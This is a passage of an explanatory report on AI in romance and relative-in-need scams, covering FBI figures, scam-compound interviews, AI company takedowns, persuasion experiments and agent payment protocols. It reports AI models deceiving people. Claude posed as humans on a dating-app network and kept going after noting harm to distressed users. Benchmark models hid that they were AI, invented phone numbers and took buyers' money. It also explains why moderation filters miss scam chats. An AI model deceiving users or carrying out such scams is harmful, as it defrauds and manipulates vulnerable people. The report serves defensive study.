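Romance complaints barely changed between 2023 and 2024 and then jumped. The jump is consistent with scammers having found a way to handle more victims at once, but a cause common to many kinds of fraud, such as more victims reporting, could also explain much of the growth. Losses to other scams that require no long courtship grew even faster than romance losses, with losses to fake technical support rising by 46% and losses to criminals posing as government officials nearly doubling. People aged 60 and over accounted for about three quarters of the increase in romance losses.

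The FBI's figures also weaken some of the evidence against Experian's earlier forecast. The 41% fall in romance scams in 2025, which counted against its prediction about pig-butchering gangs, appears to come from Javelin's survey. Only a few dozen of Javelin's respondents were probably romance scam victims, so the fall could be partly chance. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which is how pig-butchering scams usually end, rose by 48%. The complaints are better evidence here because they include far more victims, although they depend on who chooses to report.

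If automation makes scams more damaging to each victim, as Experian predicted, average losses should rise. In 2025 they rose modestly for romance scams and fell for investment fraud. The fall may mean that criminals reached more people with less money to lose, or that people with smaller losses became more willing to complain.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

For 2025, the FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the money reported lost. Investment fraud made up $632 million of those AI-related losses. Romance scams accounted for 626 complaints and $19 million, about 3% of all romance complaints and 2% of romance losses.

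The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving about $95 million of AI-related losses unassigned. Even if all of that belonged to romance scams, which is very unlikely, AI-related cases would make up only about 12% of romance losses.

Scammers may use AI more often than the low share suggests, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type, but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI.

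The count may therefore be too high. A victim who puts money into a fake platform that promises profits from an "AI trading bot" will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if people wrote every message and no trading software existed. The FTC has warned that false claims about AI products, including ones that promise to help people make money, have become more common. Since most of the AI-related losses come from investment fraud, such errors could greatly inflate the loss total.

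The count is more likely to be too low for romance scams. Victims may notice that the voice in a deepfake video does not match the lips, but text messages contain few such clues, and victims who never suspect AI have no reason to mention it.

The FBI similarly concludes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI was involved, since complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

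The complaints also provide little evidence that AI increases the loss per victim in romance scams. Romance complaints with the AI label averaged about $30,400 in losses, compared with $40,100 for all romance complaints. But victims who recognize AI may do so early and stop paying, which would lower the average for the labeled group.

The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the AI losses by 7.1 as well, to get $6.3 billion. Its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion", although the $148 billion already includes that money. The multiplier corrects only for victims who never complained, not for those who complained without mentioning AI or for complaints that mentioned AI when the criminal had not used it.

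A complaint about a person copying replies from a chatbot would get the same label as one about a program that conducted the whole courtship alone, so even accurate labels would not show whether bots run romance scams "without a human behind the keyboard". The FBI describes criminals using AI in these scams to write profiles and scripts with chatbots.

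## Who writes the messages: evidence from scam compounds, AI companies and police

Victims rarely know who wrote the messages they received. People who have worked in scam operations know more, and AI companies can examine the requests scammers sent to their models. Evidence from both groups shows that by 2025 scammers were using language models every day, mostly to help human workers write. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on accounts it closed, describes a network of dating apps that instead left most of the chatting to software.

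### Hook, line and sinker

Many romance-baiting scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups house workers and force many of them to defraud people online. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages: the hook (first contact), the line (trust-building) and the sinker (taking the money).

During the hook, workers send many opening messages, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, or approach people through fake profiles on dating sites and social media. In the first few exchanges they ask about the person's job, family, daily schedule and experience with investments. They drop anyone who seems poor, skeptical or slow to reply. They persuade the others to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site's fraud checks don't apply.

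The line takes weeks or months. The worker plays an attractive, self-made character who writes every day, shares the target's interests and gradually mentions a talent for investing. Once the target trusts this character, the sinker begins. The scammers steer the target to a fake investment platform that displays impressive gains, and often let the target withdraw a little money so that the platform seems to work. They then press for larger sums and answer later withdrawal requests with invented fees or "system errors".

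Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, found much the same course of events in 2,570 accounts from databases where victims report abuse. But each victim deals with a single character and cannot tell how many people or programs wrote its messages.

In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, low-level workers handled the hook and the line, then passed the victim to senior staff. The researchers reconstructed the staffing of a roughly 300-person division in Myanmar from insiders' accounts and data that its personnel department confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The 87% figure describes only this division, and others may have a different mix of staff, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of scam labor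 in general.

### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of daily operations.

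Workers used AI mainly to translate, polish the tone of drafts and write replies based on the chat so far. One worker who spoke no English said, "It is all ChatGPT now." Workers copied the victim's messages into ChatGPT and pasted its answers back into the conversation, so a person still handled each message.

Fewer than 35% described anything more automated, such as software that varied the opening messages or small trials of one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. One insider said that bots sent the greetings and people took over when someone replied. Gressel and colleagues heard of no case in which AI ran the whole line, or the whole scam, by itself.

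Senior specialists handled the final stage, the sinker, themselves because one clumsy message could waste weeks of work. The paper attributes this to all 145 insiders, but its list of interview themes counts 127 who described systematic handovers. Gressel and colleagues also make inconsistent predictions. In one place they expect AI to eventually run these scams from end to end, and in another they expect people to keep handling the final stage.

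At least three quarters of the 34 described AI-altered images or video, including brief video calls to make a character seem real. One man said his all-male team shared a laptop with face-swapping software so that several workers could play the same character. A person still sat in front of the camera and did the talking.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. That was a sensible way to reach trafficking survivors, but it overrepresents operations that hold many people. A gang that had replaced its chat workers with software would leave few survivors for a charity to refer, so the interviews could easily miss it. Low-level workers also see only part of the business. One said that workers handed over the account once the relationship was stable and never learned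 how the theft worked.

The 34 out of 34 result therefore shows that ChatGPT was common in the kind of compound the researchers could reach, but not that every romance scammer used it. The researchers found no fully automated scam, but this is even weaker evidence that none exist, particularly in 2026, because the interviews ended in 2025.

### Software that manages both victims and workers

For a more recent investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and the US documentary series *Frontline*, reporters examined tens of thousands of leaked files from scam centers and interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers, according to the AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

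One of the workers was Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Koorimannil posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons.

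Records that Koorimannil smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in a single month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most could have received only a message or two. This suggests that software had taken over much of the initial contact, while a person still handled the conversations that followed.

Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes two sets of programs that compounds used. The programs translate between dozens of languages, generate automated replies, help workers develop believable characters and track the workers' performance. Scammers who bought them took in tens of millions of dollars, though nobody knows how much they would have made without the programs.

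"Automated replies" could mean anything from a stock greeting to an entire courtship. But C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that analyzed the programs with the AP, found that they also help scammers pass targets from one worker to another and produce reports on employees' behavior. A compound that had automated its conversations would have little need for either function.

The compounds still held large workforces in 2026. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) cites a UN human rights office estimate that around 300,000 people work in the industry across the region. The estimate covers all kinds of scams and does not show whether the number was rising or falling.

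### Is a trafficked worker cheaper than a language model?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each request. The paper gives no figures for either cost, but a rough calculation shows when the claim could be true.

A program that replaced Koorimannil would have to chat with about 100 people a day. In the dating-app network, Claude models handled about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, or roughly 7 messages per person per day. At that rate, the program would handle about 700 messages a day, or 21,000 in a 30-day month.

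AI companies charge by the token, about three quarters of a word, for both the text a model receives and the text it produces. This estimate assumes 50-token replies and prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which were typical of a capable commercial model in 2025. For every reply, the program must also send the model its instructions and some of the earlier conversation.

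If the program needs to send only a summary and the latest messages, the input might be 3,000 tokens, and the reply costs just under 1 cent (3,000 × $3/1,000,000 plus 50 × $15/1,000,000). If it sends a couple of months of chat in full every time, the input might be 30,000 tokens, and the reply costs about 9 cents.

| What the program sends for each reply | Cost per reply | Cost per month | Cost per month if prices fall 13-fold |
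|---|---|---|---|
| A summary and recent messages (3,000 tokens) | 0.98 cents | $205 | $16 |
| The whole conversation (30,000 tokens) | 9.1 cents | $1,906 | $147 |

The insiders' claim is plausible if the program is wasteful, but doubtful if it is economical. A compound has to feed, house and guard even unpaid captives, pay recruiters, and secure protection from local authorities. Those costs could easily exceed $205 a month per worker.

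However, compounds recover some of the money by overcharging workers for basic goods and demanding a ransom from those who want to leave. One insider told the researchers that their family had paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar. Ransoms may make it profitable for a gang to hold people even when software could do the same job for less.

The last column of the table uses a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks was falling about 13-fold a year. If prices for this kind of conversation fell as fast, even the wasteful program would have become cheap within about a year of the interviews.

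But benchmarks are sets of test questions, and a model that answers them cheaply may still be bad at keeping someone's trust for two months. The estimate also leaves out the other things a scam needs, such as advertising, stolen identities, senior staff and money laundering. As the cost of messages approaches zero, those expenses increasingly determine how many scams a gang can run.

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) made a more direct comparison. It had AI agents run romance scams in a synthetic online environment and compared the cost with that of human labor in scam centers. Safety features stopped the most advanced models from running the scams, and very small models were not capable enough. Mid-sized open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, could run the scams and did not refuse, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%.

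That result contradicts what insiders said a year or more earlier, and the fall in prices may explain the difference. Still, a simulation measures a scam's running costs more reliably than its potential earnings. If a program cost a tenth as much as a worker but won over only a twentieth as many victims, a gang would be better off keeping the worker.

### The accounts that AI companies closed

OpenAI's first reports on romance scams describe AI as a writing aid. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) covers scammers, apparently in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to translate and generate short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. They often made contact by replying to social media posts about golf from American men in their 40s who worked in medicine.

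In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot used several companies' models to write emotionally persuasive replies and improve profile pictures, and its makers marketed it to romance scammers. A person still decided what to ask for and what to send. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

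An operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 had automated more. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it very likely ran from Cambodia and posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The division of labor changed from stage to stage:

- **First contact.** Scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which they paid to place on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the man was looking for and sent him on to Telegram.
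- **Trust-building.** On Telegram, the conversation came partly from automated software and partly from people who used ChatGPT to write.
- **Taking the money.** A human "mentor", again with ChatGPT's help, pressed the man to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers then invented fees to collect one last, larger payment, which they called "the kill".

Here software handled the first conversation alone and shared the second with people, which is more automation than Gressel's interviewees described as routine. OpenAI believes the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It bases that estimate largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. It also attributes much of the response to well-targeted advertising, so the chatbot may not be why the scam reached so many people.

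Other gangs were still hiring people to chat. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to create characters, forge documents, and write and translate messages. They also used it to write job advertisements that promised "chatters" flights, meals and work permits, and to record workers' debts and fines.

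AI companies see only what happens on their own models. If *Cheap Date?* is right that mid-sized open models suit these scams best, the most automated gangs may run such models on their own computers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can observe them. The companies' reports may understate how automated these scams have become. They may also overstate AI's importance, because they describe only scammers who used it, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable cases it found.

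Court cases are unlikely to show whether people or programs write the messages either. Collier (2026), in *The Romance Scam That Fooled Google and AI*, discusses a US federal case involving a man who allegedly posed as a wealthy NFL player, and calls AI "another potential weapon" for such scammers. A human defendant doesn't prove that a person wrote the messages, because every prosecution needs one, even if a program wrote them all. Only the chat records and the software itself could show who or what wrote them.

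### Dating apps in which most of the matches were software

The dating-app network comes closest to Experian's prediction of romance scams "without a human behind the keyboard". Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps targeting users in the United States and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters chatted with at least 25,000 people.

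About three quarters of the profiles a user saw belonged to AI characters, and the rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid by the task. The AI characters chatted without supervision. The studio had instructed them never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software invented "likes" and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

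The paid workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video and following users on social media. Even their messages were largely automatic, because a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Unlike in the compounds, where AI helped people keep up a conversation, the workers here were mainly there to make the software's conversations believable.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. This seems to conflict with *Cheap Date?*, which found that the safety features of advanced models hold up. The likely explanation is that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the deception or how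 the studio made money from it.

A user who matched with an AI character and never encountered one of the paid workers was talking only to AI. In that narrow sense, Experian's prediction came true in 2026. But the studio made its money by selling credits for more messages, not by having a supposed lover ask for a loan or recommend an investment. Buying credits is very different from handing over one's savings, though Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

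KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a local news report from Utah, presents the case alongside a 38% rise in romance scam losses. That rise is the FBI's figure for 2025, the year before the two weeks that Anthropic examined. Even if the apps were already running in 2025, they probably added little to the FBI's figure, because users who never discover that a match was a bot have no reason to file a complaint.

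## Experiments on whether a chatbot can win a victim's trust

The dating-app network showed that software can keep thousands of people chatting, but not that it can persuade them to hand over their savings. Experiments can compare a program with a person under similar conditions. Because ethics boards would not let researchers steal from participants, the experiments instead test whether participants will do something harmless, such as install an app.

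### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also ran the experiment that most closely resembles a romance scam. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day for seven days chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. The 22 who finished the week came from 12 countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65.

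Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though they aimed for friendship rather than romance. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

People would soon recognize a chatbot that answered instantly in long, perfect paragraphs, so the researchers built software to disguise it. Every morning, the software gave the language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) a character's life story, topics for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It split the model's replies into short bursts, added typos and waited before sending them. If a participant went quiet, it decided whether to send a friendly message. On the fourth day the character claimed to have a fever, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend to improve an app.

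On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partner with 18%.

Participants also rated both partners on questionnaires about trust and closeness. The AI agent's overall score was higher, with a p-value of 0.007. If the partners inspired equal trust, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 1,000. The evidence for the AI agent's lead was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076).

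Some participants briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided the partner was human. One asked the partner about using AI and accepted the answer that he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name, the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may instead have noticed clues all along but had no reason to take them seriously. In that case, telling people that a match may be software could help them, although a real victim has no second partner to compare.

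### Ten people against four

The percentages for the app correspond to about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test for it. Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as coming from two separate groups of 22, gives a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

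However, the same 22 people met both partners, so a paired test would be more suitable. McNemar's exact test excludes people who treated both partners alike and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The paper doesn't report how many people installed both apps, but only five values are possible.

| Installed both apps | Only the AI agent's app | Only the human partner's app | p-value |
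|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI agent's.

The AI agent also promoted a productivity app it had brought up two days earlier, while the human partner used a different story to suggest a puzzle app. Some participants may have preferred one app or story. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

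The trust scores do not depend on the apps and are the stronger result, but they may reflect the agent's attention more than its skill. The agent replied within minutes and revived conversations that had gone quiet, and participants typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. A gang could offer the same attention with software.

Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people in forced labor, so real scammers would probably do better. The agent's lead over real scammers could therefore be smaller. But a compound worker who chats with 100 people a day has much less time for each than the university staff had.

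Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 left before the end, which the researchers attributed to a lack of time or interest. Each remaining participant rated both partners, so the departures do not clearly favor either. But the results omit the people whom neither partner could interest, and a real scammer loses many targets this way. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test the first stage of the scam, when a stranger can simply stop replying, because the daily chats were compulsory.

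The researchers defend the short duration by arguing that workers often need only enough trust to hand the victim to a senior colleague. They also argue that university volunteers know more about technology than typical victims and should be harder to fool. That is plausible, but the participants had an unusual reason for trust because both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team. An app recommended by a university researcher is much more likely to be safe than one recommended by a stranger on a dating site. The researchers warn against reading the 46% as a prediction of how many people would lose money.

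The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week and win at least as much trust as briefly trained amateurs, but not that it could have obtained anyone's savings.

### Persuasion in shorter conversations

Larger experiments have compared language models with human persuaders, though not over a whole week. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53).

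The studies behind that average differ widely. Most concerned politics or health, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, where a model cannot adapt to the other person. One of the interactive studies was an earlier version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet influenced people's quiz answers more successfully than human persuaders who had an incentive to win. The meta-analysis covers research up to May 2025, so it leaves out newer models that scammers could use in 2026.

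A later experiment included a task that resembles the investment pitch at the end of a romance-baiting scam. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini, which had secret instructions to favor one fund. Others read cards that favored one fund. Finally, everyone could keep a small real bonus (about $1 in the United States) or invest it in the plan they had chosen.

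Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, and people who talked to it were more likely to invest the bonus. Explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, made no significant difference to either result, but they did make Gemini better at strengthening views participants already held. Gemini may therefore have influenced people mostly through ordinary argument.

The participants knew that they were talking to an AI and risked very little, while a romance scam victim trusts a supposed partner and may risk far more. The cards are also a weak comparison, since participants could not ask them questions. The experiment shows that a model can influence small financial decisions, but not that it does so better than a human scammer.

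In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models changed people's opinions more than control conversations did, both in writing and with a synthetic voice. But only 24 of the 171 participants were in the voice group, and no conversation lasted more than ten turns.

### Recognizing a cloned voice

In a relative-in-need scam, the criminal has minutes rather than weeks to win the victim's trust, and can use a familiar voice to do it. The scam works only if the victim believes the voice is their relative's and doesn't notice that it is artificial.

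*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *VIPBench* (2026), a much larger collection of judgments from 1,290 listeners, suggests that people take a clone for the real speaker less often, about 59% of the time. Differences in the quality of the clones may explain the gap.

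*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether participants could tell AI voices from human ones in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. On average, they did worse than chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones, and also mistook human voices for AI. Many relied on pauses, hesitation and emotion, which current software can imitate.

Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, but that people who heard a clone of a professor they knew identified it correctly in only 37% of cases. Parents might do better because they know their child's voice far better than a student knows a professor's, or worse because the caller claims that the child is in danger.

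Participants in listening tests know that some voices may be fake, which people answering a real call don't usually suspect. But participants can only listen to a recording, while someone on a real call can ask a question that only the real relative could answer, or hang up and call the relative's own number.

### Will a model play the part?

A scammer needs a model that will pose as a person and ask for money. The 2025 commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested never identified themselves as AI when instructed to pass as human.

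*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the test on a larger scale with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. The researchers asked more than 750 people in 49 countries what they would say if unsure whether they were talking to a machine. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models.

Text models that were given a role, but no instruction about whether to admit to being AI, disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers told the models with the highest rates never to say that they were AI, the rates fell to between 3% and 27%. A scammer could therefore suppress most of these disclosures with a single sentence.

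Only 31% of people's attempts to find out whether they were talking to a machine were direct questions. On dating apps people asked directly less often, probably because the question might offend a real match. More of them asked for something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. A video call is a sensible check against a text-only bot, but the studio behind the dating-app network paid people to appear on video to pass such checks.

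*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten current models would take a stranger's money. Each model played a seller on Facebook Marketplace who offers free patio furniture, discourages the buyer from collecting it and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions included no tricks to defeat safety training and never mentioned a scam. The same model also played the buyer, and no real money changed hands.

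The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 always refused to play the seller, while Kimi K3 got a payment in 99 of its 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which also protected the buyer's money. The most cautious buyers wanted proof that the seller was a real person, and all 16 of those for whom Kimi invented a phone number paid.

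In 472 conversations, the seller model recognized that it might be taking part in a scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Squire criticizes the models for considering their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture. But the instructions did not establish that the furniture didn't exist, and an honest seller might also charge for delivery in advance. A model therefore could not be certain that the sale was fraudulent, although inventing a phone number is deceptive in any case.

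Squire designed the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met their conditions, and told them that they were in a simulation, so the 61% does not measure how many people would fall for the scam. The result is better evidence that many models will carry on a scammer's conversations if the instructions resemble ordinary business. But advanced models refused to run the romance scams in *Cheap Date?*, so a model's willingness probably depends heavily on the type of scam and the wording of the instructions.

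Models appear to be more careful when someone asks for criminal advice. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases. For two models whose safety training other developers had weakened, 22.5% of answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately, compared with 5.6% across all models. However, a gang with its own playbook needs little advice but does need someone to hold the conversations, which this study did not test.

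### Why friendly messages pass the filters

If a model does not refuse, its provider can still scan conversations for signs of fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations rather than send real victims' messages to these companies. Each conversation covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. For comparison, the researchers also generated 250 conversations of each of three other kinds.

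The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter objected to at least one message.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The filters flagged some of the romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers judged every flag to be mistaken. OpenAI's filter, for instance, flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The paper's abstract therefore gives the detection rate as 0.0%.

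Even a very accurate filter will make some mistakes in a conversation this long. A week of chatting at 30 to 50 turns a day comes to roughly 280 turns. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 1,350 would raise at least one false alarm in about 19% of such conversations, close to the rate for OpenAI's filter. A stricter filter would probably also raise more false alarms about real friendships.

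Tax scams are easier to catch than romance scams because the messages contain threats and urgent demands. A romance scammer asks about the victim's day, offers sympathy and mentions a good investment, and real friends do the same. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly screen for abusive language, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a specialized fraud detector would perform.

A system that analyzes the whole conversation can look at the order and speed of events. Affection that grows unusually fast, followed by a move to a private app and then talk of investing, is more suspicious than any one of those steps. Gressel and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. Researchers have since built benchmarks for similar tasks. *PreScam* (2026) is a benchmark for using a scam's early messages to predict how it will progress, and *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) is for forecasting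 how a fraudulent phone call will unfold.

Analyzing whole conversations also has two weaknesses. If a scammer uses a chatbot only to build trust and then takes over, the AI company may never see the request for money. False alarms could also outnumber correct ones, because most conversations are honest. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations on a dating site were scams, a detector that caught 90% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of honest conversations would flag 90 scams and 999 honest conversations.

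Better tests will also need real conversations, which are hard to collect because these scams can last for months. One way to collect them is with the system that Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built for *Victim as a Service*. A language model poses as a victim and keeps scammers talking, so that researchers can study the scammers' tactics on a large scale.

### Warning someone during a scam

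A scam detector protects victims only if its warnings persuade them to stop. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) presents a prototype that uses language models to detect scams during phone calls. The prototype performed well with several models, but its developers left a user study for future work, so the results do not show whether people would obey the warnings.

*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a controlled experiment, based on a scam call from a fake prosecutor, that tested whether explanations from a language model during the call make people more aware of the danger than a single alert does. The paper notes that alerts are hard to time because the caller builds up the deception gradually. An early alert may seem baseless, while a late one may arrive after the victim has paid. Victims of romance scams are likely to be even harder to warn, because the warning contradicts someone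 they have trusted for weeks.

An AI buyer can also dismiss a good warning about a scam. In Squire's experiment, Meta's Muse model sometimes stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, the buyer, played by the same model, considered whether such a warning was a prompt injection, meaning text written to change what an AI agent does. In one case the buyer dismissed the warning, the seller went back to asking for money, and the buyer paid. An AI agent shopping for a real customer would also have to tell helpful warnings from attacks.

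## How an AI agent makes a purchase and where fraud can enter

The AI buyer in Squire's experiment never had a real card, but during 2025 and 2026 AI and payment companies prepared for agents that do. A customer might tell such an agent, for example, to buy running shoes for at most $120. In an ordinary online purchase, the shop and the bank check the buyer's behavior for signs of a thief. Many of those signs disappear when an agent does the buying, and the companies want to replace them with digital signatures. A signature can show what the customer allowed, but not whether the agent chose well or the shop is honest.

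### One purchase, step by step

| Step | What a human buyer reveals | What changes when an agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing, since the plan stays in the buyer's head | The agent's company has a record of the request, but the shop usually doesn't |
| Search | Search terms and time spent comparing | The agent may compare many shops in seconds |
| Merchant's page | Device, rough location, typing, scrolling and hesitation | The shop may see only a data center's computer |
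| Cart | Changes of mind, haste, an unfamiliar delivery address | The address remains, but the haste means nothing |
| Payment credential | Whether the buyer types, pastes or has saved the card number | The agent supplies a stored card or a substitute for it |
| Authorization by the card network and bank | Whether the amount, shop and device fit the customer's habits | The device may no longer identify the customer, who may be asleep when the bank asks for confirmation |
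| Delivery | Where the shoes went | Little |
| Dispute | Records that tie the order to the customer's device | Records that tie it to the agent, so the argument turns to what the customer told it |

Experian's *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?* lists login details, device, location and behavior as the usual grounds for trusting a buyer, and argues that an agent obscures them. Some of these signals usually remain, though. An agent that works inside the customer's own browser may still show the customer's device and location. An agent on an AI company's servers looks much the same to the shop whoever sent it, so the shop can no longer see signs of theft such as a buyer pasting in a card number or hesitating over the cardholder's address.

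A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A $180 charge for shoes looks normal to a bank that doesn't know the shopper set a $120 limit.

### Google's protocol and its mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for recording a customer's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. A person's device or a company's computer signs a mandate by using a secret key to produce a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has altered the mandate.

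The first version of AP2 had three mandates:

- **The intent mandate** records what the customer wants, for purchases made in the customer's absence. It can include the agent's restatement of the request in plain language, the permitted payment methods and an expiry time.
- **The cart mandate** records the exact products, price and delivery address. One sample in the specification is a cart with a pair of Nike Air Max 90 shoes for $120. The merchant signs first, promising to supply the goods at that price, and the customer then approves the cart, typically with a key stored on their phone.
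- **The payment mandate** tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

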